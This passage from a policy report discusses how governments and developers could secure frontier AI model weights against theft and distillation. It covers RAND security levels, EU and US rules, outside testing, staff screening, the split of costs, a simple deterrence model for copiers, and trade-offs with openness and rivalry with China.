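| Minimum security that rises with a model's abilities | Lawmakers, with a standards body such as NIST | A general duty in the EU; a duty to disclose in California; no federal minimum in the US |
| Outside testing | Independent auditors, and intelligence agencies for the highest levels | Voluntary guidance |
| Intelligence and staff screening | The NSA and other US agencies | A presidential order to form partnerships with willing companies |
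| Shared detection of copiers | Every provider of a frontier model | Limited sharing through the Frontier Model Forum |
| Antitrust cover for sharing | The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and Congress | No known guidance on distillation |
| Identity checks | Cloud companies and resellers | Contracts, and the November export rule for rented chips |
| Money | Congress and the developers | No known budget for the programme |

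### A minimum level of security

Lawmakers could use RAND's scale to base security requirements on what a model can do. They might require SL3 for every closed frontier model, SL4 for a model that could seriously help someone build a biological weapon, and SL5 for a model that can do most of its developer's research. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their SL5 standard mainly for companies approaching fully automated AI research, because they expect such a model to be worth more used inside the company than sold.

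Without a common rule, companies choose different security levels for similar dangers. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, Nevo criticised Google DeepMind for planning only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Anthropic adopted ASL-3, which is closer to SL3, because it couldn't rule out that Claude would give that kind of help.

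The EU comes closest to a legal minimum. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. "Adequate" is vague. The accompanying code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, asks each developer to name the attackers it means to keep out. These must include insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state, so a developer could probably comply with something like SL3.

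American states mostly require disclosure. Under SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, large frontier developers must publish how they protect unreleased weights, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for breaking their own published rules. They must report a theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury, so they might not have to tell the state if an intelligence service copied a model. The EU code, by contrast, calls for a report within five days of a serious breach. New York's RAISE Act will add transparency, safety and incident-reporting duties on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *NY Enacts RAISE Act Amid Federal AI Security Push*.

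A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would replace state regulation in this area with federal rules. Companies training frontier models would have to write plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and let independent organisations review their work. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the bill's sponsor hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Like H.R. 8283, the bill will lapse if it doesn't pass by 3 January.

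The administration's own policy favours voluntary measures over a compulsory minimum. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets developers voluntarily give the government access to some frontier models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. Other dangerous industries have gone further. RAND reviewed security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, where federal agencies and industry consortia introduced common standards because they thought the market alone wouldn't produce enough security. They used rewards and penalties. For AI developers, a reward could be easier access to government contracts.

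### Testing by outsiders

A developer's description of its own security is weak evidence of how well it would withstand a skilled attacker. Nevo proposes that the NSA, the US military's Cyber Command and the CIA test strategically important AI systems by attacking them every three months. They would use secret software flaws, physical break-ins and the login details of real employees, and the developer would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly. Commercial testers can't fully imitate a state because they don't have its tools.

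Nothing like this is compulsory. Early access to a model lets officials examine what it can do, but it doesn't show them whether a thief could copy the weights. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes ten practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October 2026 for handling AI agents that act without instructions. The agencies recommend independent external auditors and name the copying of weights as a particular concern, but companies can ignore the advice.

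Voluntary guidance can gain some legal force over time. For example, regulators and people suing a company over poor security could come to use NIST's draft profile for AI cybersecurity as a yardstick, according to Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*. This would be a slow way to get a minimum standard, since courts usually consider a company's security only after something has gone wrong.

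### Government intelligence and staff screening

Companies need the government most for things they can't lawfully or practically do themselves. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed days after the June executive order, gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies. The partnerships may include threat intelligence, joint attack exercises, help with vetting staff, and research that the private sector can't do alone. The order mentions both distillation and data-centre security. Government Executive (2026) described protecting American models from foreign adversaries as a heavy focus of the memorandum.

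The 120 days ended in early October, and no public list of partnerships is known. Even if all the partnerships exist, they leave out any developer that prefers not to work closely with the agencies, and a thief would have good reason to target that developer first.

Private companies may fall furthest short on staff screening. Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of vetting, from basic checks to interviews with employees and their referees. They call this the strongest practical substitute for government clearance, but aren't sure it is enough against the most capable states. Companies can't search intelligence files for a recruiter's name. Nevo proposes that government agencies develop the screening, with changes to employment law if necessary, and cites nuclear power regulation as a precedent.

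Many researchers at American AI companies were born abroad, including in China. If a clearance system shut them out, the companies would lose talented people, some of whom could go to competitors overseas. It would be better to closely screen the few hundred people who can access the weights than to moderately screen everyone.

### Shared detection and identity checks

The administration promised to help companies counter distillation in NSTM-4, the memorandum that Kratsios signed on 23 April 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) lists four commitments: to tell American companies about the copiers and their tactics, to help companies coordinate, to develop best practices with industry, and to explore ways of holding foreign copiers accountable. The Next Web called it a policy memorandum, and it included no penalties.

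The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI named companies, described their methods and recommended defences, which is some of what NSTM-4 promised. Helping companies coordinate has been harder. Copiers move to other providers, so a warning is most useful if every provider gets it quickly, but company lawyers worry that sharing warnings could break antitrust law.

Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* proposes a remedy that the US has used before. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that antitrust law shouldn't block legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information, and Congress turned this into a legal protection the following year. The same agencies could now say that AI companies may exchange details of false accounts and extraction methods, and Congress could later make that permanent. The writer's organisation, the Law Reform Institute,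 has asked the agencies for such a statement. This is probably the cheapest part of the programme. The protection should cover only security information, so that companies still face antitrust cases if they agree on prices or on which honest start-ups to refuse.

The AI Cyber Defense Act would add voluntary standards. Representatives Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, introduced it on 22 October 2026. NIST would have 180 days after the bill became law to start working with companies on protecting models. Together they would define distillation attacks and write standards for detecting and preventing them. NIST would have to publish the standards within a year of finishing them, but MeriTalk notes that the bill sets no deadline for writing them. If writing them took a year, developers could wait two and a half years for the published text. OpenAI and Anthropic changed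 their defences several times in the autumn of 2026, so detailed technical standards might be out of date by the time they were published. An agreed definition would last longer and could replace H.R. 8283's reliance on terms of service. 何 reports that critics of that bill also want federal investment in standards for detecting extraction. The AI Cyber Defense Act faces the same January deadline as the other two bills.

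Identity checks have the weakest legal basis. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, but it isn't known to have finalised the rule. The November export rule gives data centres a reason to check who rents their chips, but only the provider's contract requires a company that resells Claude's answers to find out who is buying them.

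A useful rule would resemble the one for banks, requiring resellers to establish who really owns a large customer, keep records and report suspicious patterns. It should apply only above a certain volume, because a student who spends $20 a month isn't going to reproduce a frontier model. Copiers could split their purchases to stay below the threshold, so providers would still need to link accounts. Just Security notes that industry groups have already complained about the burden H.R. 8283 would put on cloud companies.

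### Cost, time and who pays

There is no known public estimate of the cost of bringing a frontier developer to SL4. For SL5, IFP published Nevo's estimate that full-scale facilities would take "tens of billions in funding". He doesn't break the figure down, so it is only a rough guide to the scale.

The estimates of time vary partly because they describe different things.

| Source | What it covers | Estimate |
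|---|---|---|
| Nevo | A national programme to develop the tools for SL5 | Coordination over 2–3 years |
| Thiergart and colleagues | Preparing the option of SL5, then activating it | Ready by 2028 or 2029, then up to six months |
| *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* | Research and development needed for SL5 | Possibly five years |
| RAND, August 2026 | SL5 data centres that only run models | Possible with existing technology |

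The five-year figure comes from a summary of *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. *Implications of the AI security gap*, published on the forum LessWrong, similarly judges that frontier companies are at least several years from even a minimal version of SL5.

RAND's claim looks much more optimistic, but it covers only proposed data centres that would run finished models with limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A developer couldn't use one to train its next model or to serve millions of customers in the ordinary way.

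Nevo would start with small facilities of this kind, which would test the technology and could house models found to be dangerous only after training. Larger facilities would follow, owned by the government and run with private companies, like the Energy Department's national laboratories. This order makes sense because a mistake would have smaller consequences in a small facility.

Nevo gives two reasons why companies won't spend enough on their own. If a foreign state secretly altered a model for use in a future war, the developer's profits wouldn't suffer in peacetime. A developer that spends heavily on security also falls behind competitors that don't. A minimum security standard for all developers would address this disadvantage, but much of the benefit of the most expensive measures would still go to the public rather than the developer.

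That suggests splitting the cost between developers and the government. Developers could pay for SL3 and most of SL4, which protect their business from criminals, competitors and ordinary espionage. The government could pay for SL5 research and the first facilities. In NSPM-11, the White House ordered a plan for high-security computing facilities but made the facilities conditional on funding from Congress. Taxpayers may reasonably object to subsidising some of the world's most valuable companies, and Congress could ask for repayment or a share of the computing time in return.

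### How defence and penalties work together

The earlier model of a copier's choice shows why the government shouldn't drop penalties once defences improve. As before, the copy is worth 100 (*G*), an attempt costs 5 (*C*), and the chance of a penalty (*d·a·e*) is 0.09. If the penalty (*S*) is 200, the expected penalty is 0.09 × 200 = 18.

| Chance that the attempt succeeds | Value with no penalty | Value with a penalty of 200 |
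|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80 − 5 = 75 | 80 − 5 − 18 = 57 |
| 0.2 | 20 − 5 = 15 | 20 − 5 − 18 = −3 |

Deterring a copier takes both strong technical defences and a penalty. The attempt is still worth making if defences are weak, despite the penalty, or if defences are strong but there is no penalty.

An attempt is worthwhile only if its success rate is above (*C* + *d·a·e·S*) ÷ *G*. Without a penalty, this threshold is 5 percent, so the developer would have to stop 19 attempts out of 20. The penalty raises it to 23 percent, so stopping about three in four is enough.

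Better detection can stop an attempt and also makes punishment more likely. If the chance of detection rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the chance of a penalty becomes 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.162 and the expected penalty rises to 32.4. The developer then needs to stop only about 63 percent of attempts. A firewall that blocks an attacker without recording anything gives the government no evidence to act on, so some of the budget should go to good logs.

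These numbers are also illustrative. For distillation, the chance of success is better understood as the share of the copy's value that the copier gets, since even a disrupted campaign yields some answers. A copier can also try again. With no penalty and a 20 percent chance of success each time, a copier who makes ten independent attempts has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent, chance of succeeding at least once.

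### Whether a determined state gets in anyway

If the most sceptical of RAND's experts are right that no system can seriously hinder the most capable states, SL5 would cost a great deal and delay the theft of a model only slightly.

States don't put their best people on every target. According to AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, which summarises RAND's descriptions of state attackers, SL4 is meant to stop operations with budgets of up to $10 million and about 100 people. Over 100 such operations take place each year worldwide. SL5 is meant to stop operations with up to $1 billion and about 1,000 people, lasting several years. At a 20 percent chance of success and with no penalty, a $10 million operation is worthwhile on average if the model is worth more than $50 million to the thief. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, now an old model, so many frontier models would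 be worth stealing at that budget. A $1 billion operation needs a model worth more than $5 billion. A state may well value a few models that highly, but it couldn't mount an operation of that size against every new release.

Good security therefore reduces the number of thefts even if it can't prevent all of them, so SL3 and SL4 are worth having whatever one thinks of SL5.

The critics have a stronger case about the next few years. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that developers on their present path will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. Developers also can't protect their know-how as well as they can protect their weights. RAND reports that between 2012 and 2023, the computing power a language model needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months because of better methods. A rival who learns those methods still needs chips to train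 a model, which is one reason to keep chip controls alongside technical defence.

### Whether a short lead is worth protecting

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Tens of billions of dollars seems like a lot to spend on preventing theft if anyone can download a similar model four months later.

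This is a strong argument against securing every model to SL5. It also weakens the case for theft, because a spy agency that needs two years to break in would do better to wait for a comparable model it can download. In the deterrence model, a shorter lead means a lower *G*.

The four-month gap may also be partly a result of weak defences. Several leading open-weight developers are among those accused of distillation. If copying helped them keep up, better safeguards would lengthen the gap, though nobody knows by how much. The gap can also be longer than average in a particular skill, such as finding flaws in software.

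Epoch's comparison covers released models, so it provides little evidence about those a developer keeps to itself. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI industry secure unreleased models is a national security priority* argues that stolen internal models could help China build the next generation, because some automate research or produce training data. Four months could matter a great deal for such a model.

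Delaying a rival also has value even if it eventually catches up. Whitesides defends his bill by arguing that each month without theft is a month to build safeguards. If a new model can find serious flaws in hospital software, a four-month delay gives the software's makers a chance to fix many of them before criminals have a similar tool. The delay helps only if they use it, and an AI company could just as easily spend the time building something more dangerous.

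### Secrecy, power and open-weight models

Strong security can keep out legitimate researchers as well as thieves. Academics who study how models reason often need the weights, and SL5 would keep the weights in isolated rooms that few academics could enter. Fewer outsiders could then catch a developer's mistakes. Some of this loss is avoidable if the strictest rules apply only to the most dangerous models and developers fund supervised access for outside researchers. Even so, researchers who need permission from the company they are criticising are less independent than those who can download the model.

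The programme would also concentrate power. Large developers can afford hundreds of security staff and small ones can't, so a high minimum security standard for every model would shield the leaders from competition. Tying the standard to a model's dangerous abilities, rather than to company size or ordinary commercial value, would spare most start-ups.

If the government owned and guarded the building where a developer's weights were stored, the developer would find it harder to refuse a use it thought wrong. In NSPM-11, Trump ordered national security agencies to make sure that no company can disable or restrict an AI system the military depends on without the government's approval. Congress could write limits into the funding, including independent oversight and a rule that storing a model gives the government no right to use it.

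RAND says there is no longer any value in securing particular copies of a model once its developer has published the weights. Similarly, the EU code exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable one is available for download. Technical defence is still useful for other models, but the decision to publish matters more than any security measure because nobody can reverse it. RAND suggests that developers base that decision on whether a model's risks justify controlling access.

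### Rivalry with China

If the United States secured its models without any agreement, Beijing might see this as an attempt to gain a permanent advantage. It could spend more on spying, speed up its own development, or restrict exports of minerals that American industry needs. US export controls have already provoked threats of that kind.

Defence is among the less provocative things Washington could do, though. Securing American data centres deprives China of nothing it was entitled to, and Chinese developers can secure theirs too. Both countries would benefit if criminals couldn't steal their models. Washington could publish most of its security standards, as Thiergart and colleagues have done with theirs, because RAND's basic measures don't depend on secrecy.

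Better security might also slightly reduce the pressure on AI developers to rush. A developer that expects a rival to steal its model within weeks gains little by pausing for tests, because the rival can run the copy without waiting. If the weights are secure, the developer can pause without losing its lead to theft. It could also use that security to race ahead, so the effect depends on how governments and companies use the extra time.

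A treaty limiting AI development would also need much of this programme, since limits on a model do little if someone can steal it. Each government would want its own models secure against theft before it let foreign inspectors near them. The necessary security features in AI chips take years to develop, according to Thiergart and colleagues, so work on them would have to start well before the treaty took effect.
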